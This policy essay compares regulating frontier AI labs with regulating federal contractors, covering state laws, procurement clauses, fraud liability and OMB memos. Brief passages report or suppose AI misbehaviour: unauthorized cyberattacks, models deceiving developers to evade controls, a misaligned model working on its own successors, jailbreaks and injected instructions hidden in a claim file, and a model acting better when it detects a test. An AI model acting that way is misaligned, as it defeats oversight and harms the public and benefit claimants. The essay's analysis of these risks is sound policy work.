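# Should AI safety regulation target frontier labs or government contractors?

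## The firms and the rules in question

AI safety regulation consists of the laws, contract terms and government orders that aim to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. The US debate now mostly concerns large general-purpose models, the kind that run chatbots and coding agents. Such a model is a program whose behavior comes from billions of numbers, called parameters or weights. A company trains the model by feeding it enormous amounts of data and adjusting these numbers step by step. Few companies can afford to train the most advanced models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) counted five to ten US firms that build them, at a cost of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

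A safety rule could apply to firms that sell to the federal government, which would have to accept its safety terms as a condition of payment, or to firms that build the most capable models, whoever their customers are. These are different groups of firms. A consulting company that has never trained a model can hold a federal contract to install one, and a lab could train the most powerful model in the world without selling any use of it to an agency. The choice of target also affects how early in a model's life the rule can take effect.

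### Frontier labs, laggards and contractors

A *frontier lab*, or leading developer, is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the usual examples. A firm that only builds products on other companies' models does not qualify, however good those products are. The definition doesn't depend on revenue or headcount, although laws often use such figures as stand-ins because they are easier for officials to check than capability.

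A *laggard* is a developer, in any country, whose best model trails the leading ones by months or more. Laggards range from start-ups to rich companies with thousands of engineers. Because the label is relative, a company that once led the field can become a laggard when competitors overtake it, even though its model is as capable and dangerous as before. Lawmakers sometimes treat being behind and being small as the same thing, although a large laggard is a different case. The findings in California's 2025 frontier law, whose text is in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI legislation, include the aim of avoiding "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

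A *government contractor* is a firm that the US federal government pays for goods or services. The definition doesn't depend on whether the firm builds, resells or uses AI models, so a maker of aircraft parts whose staff use a chatbot for paperwork is as much a contractor as a lab that sells the Pentagon a custom model. A university with a federal research grant, or a state that takes highway funds, also accepts duties along with the money, but it isn't a contractor because it isn't selling anything to the government.

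Attempts to turn these definitions into law refer to *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). California sets its threshold for a "frontier model" at 10^26 operations, and Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the same figure in the New York and Illinois laws and in a federal draft. A chip performing 10^15 operations per second would take about 3,200 years to reach that total, and ten thousand such chips running without a pause would take about four months.

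The California total includes the original training run and any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) the developer adds later. It leaves out the computation a finished model uses to answer a question, which also matters. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, which did better on many tasks the more time it had to think. So training compute measures one input to a model's abilities rather than the abilities themselves.

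An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters (weights) the developer publishes, so that anyone can run or alter it. A lab that keeps its weights on its own servers and sells access can watch for misuse, cut off a customer or withdraw the model. Once a developer has published the weights, it doesn't control the machines that hold copies, and people with modest skills can remove the safeguards through further training.

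### Who falls where

Sorting firms by capability and by federal payment gives four boxes.

| | The federal government pays it | The federal government does not pay it |
|---|---|---|
| **At the frontier** | OpenAI; Google; Anthropic (a hard case) | A leading lab that sells only to consumers and businesses (mostly hypothetical today) |
| **Not at the frontier** | Palantir; Amazon's cloud business; consultancies that install AI for agencies | DeepSeek; start-ups with no federal customers |

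The top right box is close to empty, so a rule for contractors would currently cover nearly all the leading labs. But a lab could move into that box by declining federal work or letting a contract lapse, whereas to leave the top row it would have to stop building leading models. A rule for contractors would also cover the bottom left box, which holds a great many firms whose work has nothing to do with the most capable systems.

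Several companies are hard to classify. Anthropic is one, because a lab can sell to some agencies while another excludes it, as the Defense Department tried to do to Anthropic in 2026. Such a lab remains a contractor as long as any agency pays it. But the power to set terms comes from individual contracts, so an agency that refuses to buy from a lab has no contract in which to ask for safer practices. It can only threaten to keep excluding the lab, which works only if the lab wants the agency's business again.

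Palantir, a data-analysis company with large defense and intelligence contracts, is mainly an integrator. It connects models trained by other firms to an agency's records and software. It is a contractor but not a frontier lab, and "laggard" doesn't describe it well either, since its business does not depend on training general-purpose models that compete with the leaders. An agency can require Palantir to test the assembled system, keep logs and limit what the model is allowed to do, but Palantir cannot change how the model was trained. A duty about training would have to be written into Palantir's own contract with the developer through a flow-down clause, a term that a main contractor must also impose on its suppliers.

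Cloud companies can make the chain longer still. An agency may use a leading lab's model through Amazon or Microsoft, pay the cloud company, and sign nothing with the lab. Federal money still reaches the lab, but on a strict reading the cloud company is the contractor and the lab is its supplier. Cloud companies also train their own models, so the same corporation can be a reseller in one transaction and a developer in another.

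DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its models, has no US federal contract and so no federal payment to lose. An American firm could download the weights and build a product on them, and an agency could refuse to buy that product or set conditions on it. Those conditions would bind the American seller but not DeepSeek. A rule based on capability has trouble here as well. California's definition of a frontier developer covers any "person" who has trained a model above the compute threshold, regardless of nationality, but a penalty would be hard to enforce against a company with no office or assets in the country.

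### Which harms, and at what stage

Frontier safety laws cover a fairly narrow range of harms. California's statute defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be a serious crime such as murder or theft if a human did it; or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

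Some items on that list concern people who use a model to do damage, and others concern systems that act against their developers' intent, which researchers often call *misalignment*. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026) reports that frontier models have already carried out unauthorized cyberattacks, so misalignment is no longer only hypothetical. California also requires developers to report certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, and a federal bill summarized in Office of Representative Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026) would treat such deception similarly.

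A different sort of harm arises when a government agency relies on a wrong output to rule on a benefit claim, screen a traveler or pick a military target. Even an old, simple system far from the frontier can deny thousands of people money they are owed. State frontier laws are poorly suited to preventing this harm. California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists this exemption among the amendments to the bill. Congress has done a little to address the problem. The 2026 defense authorization act requires intelligence agencies to track and evaluate the safety, efficacy and fairness of the AI models they use, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

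These harms arise at different points in a model's life, beginning with training. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that if a model develops a tendency to deceive the people who run it, it will probably do so during training, which is also when its capabilities and tendencies are hardest to assess. Customers who receive the model later have little ability to find or fix such a flaw. The lab's security also matters during training, because a foreign government that stole a powerful training method could use it to build dangerous models even if the lab never released anything.

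Companies use new models for their own coding and research before any outsider sees them. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a misaligned model that helps to create its successors, or that monitors the company's defenses against intruders and disloyal staff. A fault in that model could then spread through everything the company builds. They also imagine a developer that keeps a powerful model to itself and uses it to make money on the financial markets. Neither case involves a customer, public or private, who could object. California requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to send the state's emergency services office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months.

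Once a model is released to the public, some people will try to *jailbreak* it, which means tricking it into producing material that its safeguards should block. Others will hide instructions on web pages to make AI agents that read them act against their users. Release also makes help with cyber or biological attacks a practical worry for the general public. For an open-weight model, it is the developer's last chance to prevent such help.

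An agency may start using the model later still, with its own records and software and an official who may or may not check the model's answers. Many errors come from that combination, and the agency and its integrator are better placed than the lab to catch them.

The order of events supports Ball and Ramakrishnan's conclusion that regulation should target the large developers as companies. They were arguing for that view, so their choice of examples deserves some caution, but the stages themselves are not in dispute. An amendment filed in June with the House Rules Committee (2026) defines AI security risk to include development, training, testing, deployment, use and release. It is unclear how much a buyer at the end of this chain can influence what happens at the start. An agency can demand evidence about training and internal use before it signs a contract, but only from a lab that wants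 the sale, and by then the model may have been running inside the company for months.

### The law in December 2026

Congress has passed no general safety statute for frontier models. AI bills were still in committee when Newsweek published *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), ahead of the Congress that convenes in January. California, New York and Illinois have their own frontier laws. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the Illinois law is the first to require developers to hire independent auditors every year. Agencies can also write safety terms into their contracts. The executive branch has relied on direct pressure and a voluntary testing program that the president ordered in June. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants binding federal rules, describes in *The Path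 for Federal Frontier AI Governance* how the administration restricted Anthropic's most advanced models that month and asked OpenAI to hold one back. The group calls the result de facto licensing and points out that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks.

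## How a condition on federal money binds a company

A *funding condition* is a duty that a firm, a university or a state takes on by accepting government money. Anyone can avoid it by turning the money down, whereas an ordinary law against dumping chemicals in a river covers every factory on the bank. In *procurement*, a government's buying of goods and services, these conditions are usually contract clauses.

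In 2026 the Department of Energy began putting an AI clause into its contracts. The clause covers the accuracy and political neutrality of AI models rather than catastrophic risk, but an agency would follow the same steps to add a safety clause.

### From the president's order to the clause

The requirement began with an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), that President Trump signed on July 23, 2025. The order gives instructions only to government officials, so it placed no new duty on AI companies at that point. Agency heads may buy only large language models (the kind behind chatbots) that developers built according to two "Unbiased AI Principles", and they must write that requirement into each new contract. The contract must also make the vendor pay to take the model out of service if the agency ends the contract because the vendor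 broke these terms.

The order gave the Office of Management and Budget, which supervises agencies' spending and management, 120 days to work out the details, and the office took three weeks longer. Its memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), lists the documents that agencies must request from every vendor, such as an acceptable use policy and a summary of the model's training, risks and test scores. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to change their purchasing policies. The memo lapses after two years unless the office's director extends it, so the condition could disappear without a vote in Congress.

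Most federal contracts follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), and amending it normally requires publishing a draft and waiting for comments. An agency can move faster by issuing a *deviation*, which replaces part of the regulation for some or all of its contracts. The Department of Energy's *PF 2026-26 Class Deviation to Adopt Revolutionary FAR Overhaul (RFO) Part 27*, for example, gives contracting offices substitute text on patents and data to follow in place of the codified rule. The General Services Administration, which buys on behalf of many agencies, used a deviation for its own AI clause, as Will reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026).

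The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) is an acquisition letter, an instruction to the department's contracting officers, who have authority to sign for the government. It took effect on May 8, the day the department issued it. Officers must put the attached clause into new contracts in which AI is a predominant part of the purchase. Where practicable, they should also add the clause to existing contracts for language models, at the latest when they extend those contracts.

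The exceptions are large. The letter leaves out national security systems and the management and operating contracts under which companies and universities run the department's national laboratories. It allows an exemption for common products in which AI is a minor element, such as Microsoft Word. The budget office's memo also excludes AI that a contractor chooses to use for its own administration. A contractor that makes aircraft parts and uses a chatbot only for paperwork would therefore have no obligations under this policy.

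### What the contractor promises

The duty starts when a company signs the contract. It agrees to design, configure and run the AI systems it provides "under this Contract" according to the principles, document the systems' known weaknesses, and fix repeated errors at its own expense. Several terms resemble those in a safety law. The contractor must give written notice before it makes material changes to a model's architecture, training data or safety policies that are likely to affect what the government receives. On request, it must describe its red-teaming (attempts by testers to make the model misbehave) and how it monitors the model after release.

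These duties apply only to systems that the company supplies to the department. A lab that sold the department one model and kept a stronger one for its own research would not have to notify the department about the stronger one.

If the department finds a serious breach, it can give the contractor written notice and a deadline to fix it. After that it can withhold payment for the affected work, suspend particular functions of the AI system or terminate the contract. It can also record the breach in the contractor's past-performance evaluation, which other agencies consult when choosing between bidders. None of this requires a court order. A contractor that disagrees usually has to keep working and seek money afterwards, as the procurement-law scholar Jessica Tillipman explains in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026).

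The department still has to find out that something is wrong. Under the clause, the contractor runs the bias tests, checks its own compliance once a year and hands over a summary if an officer asks for one. Hickok (2026) criticizes the budget office's memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves in this way. The department's letter calls for validation testing before a system goes into use and mentions independent testing, but the clause, unlike Illinois's frontier law, doesn't require the company to hire an outside auditor.

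### When a broken promise becomes fraud

Some federal clauses require a *certification*, a signed statement that the company complies. The Department of Energy's AI clause has no formal certification, but it does include the yearly check and a warranty that the contractor used reasonable processes to promote factual output. A company can still commit fraud under such a clause, because a request for payment can itself be misleading under the False Claims Act.

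Congress passed the False Claims Act in 1863 against contractors who cheated the Union army. Today anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for federal money owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. An employee who learns of the fraud can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of what the court awards, so the government may learn of breaches that inspectors would miss.

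The leading case on unspoken promises is the Supreme Court's *Universal Health Servs. v. United States ex rel. Escobar* (2016). A Massachusetts clinic billed Medicaid, the public health program for poor patients, for counseling by mostly unlicensed staff. A teenage patient died after a reaction to a drug one of them prescribed, and her mother and stepfather sued under the False Claims Act. The justices held unanimously that a bill can be a false claim if it describes a service but hides a serious breach of the rules for providing it, even if nobody signed a statement of compliance.

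The test of *materiality* is also demanding. The breach has to matter to the government's decision to pay, and a minor one doesn't count. Calling a requirement a condition of payment is relevant but not decisive. If an agency knows about a breach and pays in full anyway, that is very strong evidence that the requirement was not material.

Under the Department of Energy's clause, the contractor agrees that compliance is a "material" requirement and a condition of payment, as the budget office had told agencies to specify. Fox Rothschild (2026), a law firm, discusses similar wording in a March 2026 clause on contractors' diversity programs in light of *Escobar*. The label helps the government's case but doesn't settle it, because a court will also look at what the agency did when it learned of earlier breaches.

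Agencies buy AI models knowing that they make mistakes. NYU's *Federal AI Contracts and the New Era of False Claims Act Enforcement* (2025) argues that courts will therefore find it hard to decide whether a flaw is material, since the government may have accepted the risk. It will also be hard to prove what the company knew. These problems are worst for promises about how well a model performs. A promise to run a particular test, or to report an incident within a set number of days, is easier to enforce because someone can check whether it happened. An agency writing a safety clause would do better to require specific actions than a "safe" model.

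Cybersecurity clauses show that the False Claims Act can be applied to technical promises. The Justice Department's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144* describes a June 2026 settlement with LOGZONE, a small Navy contractor. Officials had scored its security controls at -170 on a scale from -203 to 110. In September, Honeywell Aerospace agreed to pay $2,042,518 to settle allegations about one of its units, according to Shumaker's *DOJ's $2 Million Honeywell Settlement Reinforces Cybersecurity as a False Claims Act Risk*. LOGZONE also settled allegations, and the Justice Department notes that there was no finding of liability against it.

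Damages under the act grow with the government's loss, so a lab that lied about a safety test would owe little if the contract was small, no matter how dangerous its model was. The government could also temporarily bar the lab from all new federal contracts.

### Down the supply chain

The Department of Energy's clause "flows down to all subcontractors at all tiers". Suppose the department hires a consultancy to build a tool that searches its documents. The consultancy rents a language model from a cloud company, which gets it from the lab that trained it. The consultancy has to put a version of the clause into its contract with the cloud company, and the cloud company has to do the same with the lab. The lab now has duties that come from the department, although the two have no contract with each other.

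The department's contract is with the consultancy, so it enforces the condition by withholding the consultancy's money, and the consultancy then has to recover its loss from the cloud company. The lab also has to agree to the condition. A leading lab that sells the same access to millions of customers may refuse special terms for one of them, and the letter does not specify whether such a supplier counts as a subcontractor. The budget office's memo acknowledges that an agency buying through a reseller or integrator depends on the developer's cooperation to learn about the model or have it changed.

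Contractors have reasons to impose terms on their suppliers even when no clause requires it. Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, points out that the main contractor faces liability under the False Claims Act if a supplier's failure makes the contractor's own statements false. The contractor will therefore want the supplier to promise incident reports, cooperation with audits and limits on training with government data. This is probably the best argument that conditions on contractors can reach frontier labs indirectly.

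### Three ways to create a requirement

Tillipman's article is about the voluntary testing program that Trump ordered in June 2026, under which developers can give the government access to powerful models up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. Tillipman argues that federal purchasing could make the program compulsory for suppliers anyway, and describes three ways this could happen.

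Congress could write the requirement into a statute on federal purchasing, as it did for technology that people with disabilities can use. This route has the clearest legal authority and is public. The executive branch could act on its own through orders, budget-office memos and acquisition rules, as it did with the AI clause at the Department of Energy. Individual agencies could also add the condition to their purchases informally, without a general rule. For example, an agency might give credit for taking part in the testing program when comparing bids, or a contracting officer might consider participation when judging whether a bidder is reliable enough to hold a contract.

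The informal method is the quickest, but it is also the hardest for outsiders to follow because the requirement is spread across thousands of separate purchases. A company that loses a bid can challenge the scoring it was shown, but it may be unable to challenge the test behind the score, since a classified benchmark determines which models the program covers.

However the requirement arises, an agency can apply it as a pass/fail floor or as an advantage in scoring. A floor disqualifies any bidder whose model has not gone through the test, whatever its price. With a scoring advantage, an untested bidder can still win, but a tested one gets a better technical rating or is judged less risky. A footnote in the budget office's memo lets agencies use vendors' disclosures to compare offers as well as to check compliance, provided that the solicitation includes this among its evaluation factors.

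Tillipman thinks the scoring advantage often has more effect at first, because companies change their behavior before anyone announces a mandate. That seems right where several bidders offer similar products. But a lab with clearly the best model could skip the test, lose a few points and still win, so only a minimum requirement would bind it.

### How guidance hardened, and how it softened again

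Tillipman's evidence that preferences turn into mandates comes from two older programs. One is FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, a common security review for cloud services. It began in 2011 as budget-office guidance on how agencies should approve these services. Agencies preferred a shared review to repeating the analysis themselves, so cloud companies soon needed it in practice to sell to the government. Congress put the program into law in 2022.

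The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) took years to reach defense contracts. In 2010 an executive order set up a common system for handling sensitive but unclassified information. The Defense Department later required contractors holding such information to follow a federal list of security controls, but for years they largely vouched for their own compliance. CMMC added several levels of checks, up to assessment by an outside firm or the government, and the department started writing it into contracts in November 2025. DefenseScoop (2026) reported in June that outside assessments would begin in November 2026 for many contractors.

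On July 13, three weeks after Tillipman's article appeared, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) announced in *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) that it was suspending this second phase. For now, purchasing officials may ask only for self-assessments, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider (2026). The department had also asked contractors for their views and received more than 1,100 responses, totaling over 10,000 pages, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). More than half supported the pause, and many objected to the cost for smaller firms. Several months into the suspension, the law blog Inside Government Contracts reported that contractors still faced uncertainty.

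The department dropped the independent check, which was the most expensive part for contractors and the part most like an outside audit of an AI lab. It needed only an announcement to do so, whereas FedRAMP is backed by a statute and would be harder to suspend. The underlying security duties remain in force, and the Justice Department can still sue over them, so Tillipman's account of hardening holds for the basic requirement.

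### Grants, special agreements and states

The government uses contracts to buy things for its own use, and grants to fund other people's work that serves a public purpose, such as medical research. Contracts and grants have separate rulebooks, so a new contract clause doesn't apply to a university that trains models with grant money unless an agency extends it. The Department of Energy extended its ban on buying certain foreign drones to grants and other awards, but its AI letter, *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-02* (2026), covers only contracts. Contractors and grant holders face a similar risk of fraud liability. Thompson Grants' *Be Careful What Certifications You Sign (Even Those You Don’t Sign)* warns that conditions added by executive order can expose grant holders to the False Claims Act as well.

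The Defense Department can also sign *other transaction* agreements, which are flexible deals designed to attract companies that avoid ordinary government contracts. These agreements fall outside the common acquisition rulebook, so its standard clauses and dispute procedures don't apply unless the parties agree to them. Tillipman notes in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that the two-year agreement Anthropic received in July 2025, worth up to $200 million, was of this type. A safety clause added to the rulebook would not have covered that agreement.

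Congress can also attach conditions to the money it gives state governments. In 1987 the Supreme Court allowed it to hold back 5 percent of certain highway funds from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol. Congress must state such conditions clearly and connect them to the purpose of the money. It also can't apply so much pressure that states have no real choice. In 2012 the Court found that Congress had done this by threatening to withhold states' existing Medicaid money if they refused to expand the program.

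In 2025 politicians in Washington tried to use conditions on federal money to stop states from regulating AI. A Senate proposal tied federal broadband money to a ten-year halt on enforcing state AI laws, but on July 1 senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal from a budget bill. Three weeks later the White House published its AI Action Plan. Under the plan, agencies that hand out AI-related funds were to consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" and limit awards if the state's rules might make the money less effective, according to Route Fifty's *Trump's AI Action Plan targets states with 'burdensome' regulations*. In December an executive order directed the Commerce Department to withhold part of the broadband money from states whose AI laws it considered onerous.

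Supporters wanted to prevent a patchwork of state rules. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a right-leaning think tank, welcomed the plan for that reason but thought Congress still needed to legislate. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union objected that the president was acting beyond any law Congress had passed. The objection is serious because the power to attach conditions to federal spending belongs to Congress, and an agency can add only those that a statute allows. Illinois enacted its frontier law in 2026 despite the threat.

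### Research on people

Human-subjects research illustrates how far a funding condition reaches. Under the Common Rule, which a group of federal agencies adopted in 1991, a review board must approve most research on people in advance, and participants must normally give informed consent. The rule covers research that those agencies conduct or fund, so it generally doesn't apply when a company experiments on its own customers with its own money.

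For a week in January 2012, Facebook changed the news feeds of 689,003 users, showing some of them fewer posts with positive words and others fewer posts with negative words. *Experimental Evidence of Massive-Scale Emotional Contagion Through Social Networks*, published in 2014 by Adam Kramer of Facebook and two academic co-authors, reported that people who saw fewer positive posts wrote fewer positive words, and that the reverse happened in the other group. The effects were tiny, but many users were angry that nobody had asked them. Cornell University, where one of the co-authors worked, had decided that its review board did not need to examine the study because Facebook ran the experiment and Cornell's researchers saw only the results. The journal then published a statement of concern, in which it acknowledged that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the Common Rule.

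If a university had run Facebook's study with a federal grant, a review board would have had to examine it. Facebook had more subjects than almost any university could recruit, but the rule did not apply because federal money did not fund the study. Similarly, an AI safety rule tied to federal funding could cover a modest academic model and miss a much more capable one that a company trained with investors' money.

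Governments have partly closed this gap by tying the duty to the activity rather than the funding. The Food and Drug Administration requires consent and board review for trials of the drugs and devices it regulates, whoever pays for them. Since 2002, Maryland has required anyone who does research on people in the state to follow the federal protections. Law professor James Grimmelmann argued that Facebook had broken that law.

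### How far a condition may go

A president who creates a contract condition without new legislation usually relies on the Procurement Act of 1949, which lets the president set policies for an "economical and efficient" system of federal purchasing. In 1979 a federal appeals court in Washington allowed President Carter to require contractors to follow guidelines on wages and prices. The judges looked for a close enough link between the condition and the act's purpose, and found one because lower prices would plausibly save the government money.

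In September 2021, President Biden signed an order requiring contractors' employees to be vaccinated against COVID-19, on the argument that healthier workers would mean fewer delays and lower costs. Federal appeals courts for the Fifth, Sixth and Eleventh Circuits, which cover much of the South and Midwest, ruled against the government at a preliminary stage. Judges on the Fifth Circuit objected that the same reasoning would let a president order contractors' staff to lose weight. The Ninth Circuit, in the West, upheld the mandate in April 2023, but Biden revoked it the next month and the court later vacated its decision. The Supreme Court never settled the question.

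Requirements that a model be reliable in an agency's own work and that the company report security flaws in it have an obvious link to efficient purchasing. The link is much weaker for a rule about models that a lab uses internally or sells only to other customers. The government could argue that an accident with one of those models would disrupt an important supplier, but that resembles the argument about sick workers. Congress could avoid the problem by writing the condition into a separate statute.

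Even Congress can't attach whatever conditions it likes to federal money. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court considered a law under which groups receiving money to fight HIV and AIDS had to adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Some groups feared this would alienate the sex workers they were trying to help. The Court struck down the condition six to two. The majority held that Congress may decide what its money pays for but may not use the money to control what recipients say outside the funded program.

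That ruling is about speech, and the Constitution gives much less protection to other conduct. In 2006 the Court had unanimously upheld a law that cut off federal funds to universities that denied military recruiters the same access as other employers, even though the condition applied well beyond any funded project. A duty to run safety tests on every model a lab builds would probably be more like the recruiting rule. But a duty to keep certain opinions out of a chatbot that the lab sells to the public would be more like the prostitution pledge if courts treat the chatbot's answers as the company's speech, a question they have not settled. The Department of Energy's clause avoids most of this problem because it covers only systems that a company supplies under the contract.

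## The case for setting standards through government purchasing

The most obvious reason to start with contractors is speed, because an agency can put a safety duty into its next contract, whereas a general AI safety law has to pass both houses of Congress. Supporters also argue that government AI affects people who cannot get the same service elsewhere, that the company installing a model has much control over how safely it works, and that agencies could build expertise by testing systems together. The argument about installers is the strongest. The one about shared testing depends on a plan that several large agencies were not ready to follow.

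### Setting terms without a new law

Contracting officers face very few limits on what they can require in a contract, as Eyre argues in *Promoting Competition in Federal AI Procurement*, a Vanderbilt University policy paper. Presidents have long used this freedom to make policy. In 1941 Franklin Roosevelt ordered agencies to put a ban on racial discrimination into defense contracts, 23 years before Congress outlawed it for private employers in general. George W. Bush made contractors post notices about workers' right not to join a union, and Barack Obama made them offer seven days of paid sick leave.

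Eyre adds that every order on this list that was challenged in court survived. But the list is selective. In 1996 a federal appeals court struck down President Clinton's order against contractors that permanently replaced striking workers, because it conflicted with labor law. Courts later split over President Biden's vaccine mandate.

Governments often don't use their purchasing power to set standards for AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) recommends setting them through contract language, which is politically easy and needs no new AI legislation. But its analysis of state AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah found that 77 percent of the provisions were boilerplate. Only 5.3 percent dealt with transparency, 3.0 percent with cybersecurity, and 2.4 percent with fairness and accountability.

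An administration can also use purchasing terms to ask for fewer safeguards, and it can do so without Congress, just as it can add a safety clause. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and the defense secretary labeled the company a supply-chain risk, which lets the department exclude its products. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported in March that the General Services Administration had drafted purchasing guidance with "all lawful uses" language, which would make it harder for a vendor to forbid particular uses.

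### The budget office's 2025 memos

In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued two memos that set the main federal rules for agencies' own AI. They replaced two memos from the Biden administration but kept the idea of minimum safeguards. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces both administrations' rules on AI use to the same decade of work by advocates, companies and academics.

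OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) applies stricter rules to "high-impact" AI. A system is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects people's rights, safety or access to government services, even if a human makes the final decision. The memo presumes that certain uses qualify, including deciding who gets benefits, identifying criminal suspects, diagnosing patients and assessing foreigners who want to enter the country. An official who disagrees about a particular system has to explain why in writing.

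Before an agency uses a high-impact system, it must test the system and write an impact assessment, and someone at the agency who didn't help develop the system must review the assessment. Afterwards the agency must monitor the system, train its operators, keep suitable human oversight and take feedback from the public. People harmed by a decision should get a timely human review and, where appropriate, a chance to appeal. Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to document that they were following these practices, and must stop using any system that doesn't comply.

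An agency's chief AI officer can waive a required practice if it would increase overall risk or create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", but the agency must publish a summary of the waiver. Small, short pilot programs are exempt.

OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) extends these duties to contracts that agencies put out to bid from September 30, 2025. Each contract must ensure compliance with the practices for high-impact uses and let the agency evaluate the system regularly. The agency must use its own test data for independent evaluations, and the vendor should not be able to see that data, because it could then tune the system to pass. The contract must also forbid the vendor from training its commercial models on nonpublic agency data without consent.

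The memo is less strict about updates. It only encourages agencies to require that a new version meet performance standards before the vendor installs it, or that the vendor restore the old version if the new one fails.

### People who cannot choose another provider

A veteran with a disability claim has no alternative to the Department of Veterans Affairs, whereas someone who dislikes a company's chatbot can switch to a competitor. Agencies reported 445 high-impact AI uses in their 2025 inventories, 215 of them at that department, according to Government Executive (2026). Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* classifies 166 of the department's AI uses, or 45 percent of its list, as health and medical services.

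The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Promoting Responsible Evaluation and Procurement to Advance Readiness for Enterprise-wide Deployment* (2024) lists three cases of harm. In one, a program that scored patients' risk of drug addiction led to people in severe pain being denied painkillers. In another, a translation tool's errors at an immigration court led to a Pashto-speaking Afghan refugee being denied asylum. In the third, mortgage software turned down applicants of color whose backgrounds resembled those of white applicants.

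These cases support contract standards less than they seem to. Only the translation tool was used at a federal agency. The addiction score was used across several states, and the mortgage software was part of government-sponsored companies' lending process, so a clause in federal agencies' contracts would probably not have covered either. All three cases also predate today's leading models.

A more basic objection is that the agency makes the decision and could bear the duty itself. France's Digital Republic Act of 2016 works this way. According to Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (2026), people in France must receive notice when the government automates a decision about them, can appeal to a human reviewer, and can request records about the algorithm. Such a law protects people even when the agency's own staff, rather than a contractor, wrote the software.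 The lack of choice is a good reason to regulate how the government uses AI, and contract terms are one of several ways to do it.

The argument applies least well to defense. People in a war zone have even less choice than benefit claimants, but both OMB memos exclude AI that is part of a national security system, a category that includes intelligence work and weapons. Intelligence agencies are fully exempt from the high-impact practices.

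### A benefits tool, from training to use

Suppose an agency that receives 100,000 disability claims a year hires a consultancy to build a screening tool. The tool reads each file and flags claims that look ineligible, and a caseworker then decides. The consultancy rents a commercial language model from a lab, gives it the eligibility rules and writes its instructions. The example is invented, but each of these faults could plausibly occur in such a system.

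| What goes wrong | Where it starts | What a contract standard can do |
|---|---|---|
| The tool applies last year's eligibility rules | Installation | Tests on recent claims expose the error, and the consultancy updates the rules |
| Caseworkers accept every flag without reading the file | The agency's office | Logs show that nobody ever overrules the tool, and the agency retrains its staff |
| The model misreads handwritten forms | Mostly training | Tests can expose the problem, and the consultancy can send those forms to a person |
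| A new version of the model makes new mistakes | The lab's update | The agency gets notice and tests again, but can go back only if the lab still offers the old version |
| A claimant hides text in a file that tells the model to approve it | Training and installation | Tests catch known tricks, and the consultancy can limit what the tool is able to do |
| The model behaves better when it recognizes a test | Training | Very little, because ordinary tests make the model look safe |

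The consultancy or the agency can fix the first two faults without the lab's help. They can also limit the damage from some faults that began in training, which is the best reason to give the installer its own duties. A lab that sells one model to millions of customers doesn't know this agency's eligibility rules or forms.

However, the standard has to require the right test. Suppose 90 percent of claims are typed, and the tool wrongly flags 4 percent of those and 12 percent of the handwritten ones. The overall error rate is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 12 = 4.8 percent. The tool would meet a contract limit of 5 percent, even though people who write by hand are three times as likely to be wrongly flagged. The OMB memos set no error rates, so the agency has to think of this itself and set a separate limit for handwritten claims.

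Rare faults are harder to find. If the model makes a serious mistake on one claim in 100,000, a test on 10,000 old claims has only about a 10 percent chance of catching it. The agency can accept that, since the mistake would happen about once a year and the claimant could appeal. The same odds would be unacceptable for the catastrophes that California's frontier law covers.

Agencies usually can't look inside the model for the cause either. If an agency lacks access to a model's code or data, OMB lets it test by sending questions to the service and observing the answers. Such testing can find the handwriting problem, but it probably can't reveal a model that behaves differently when it is being tested.

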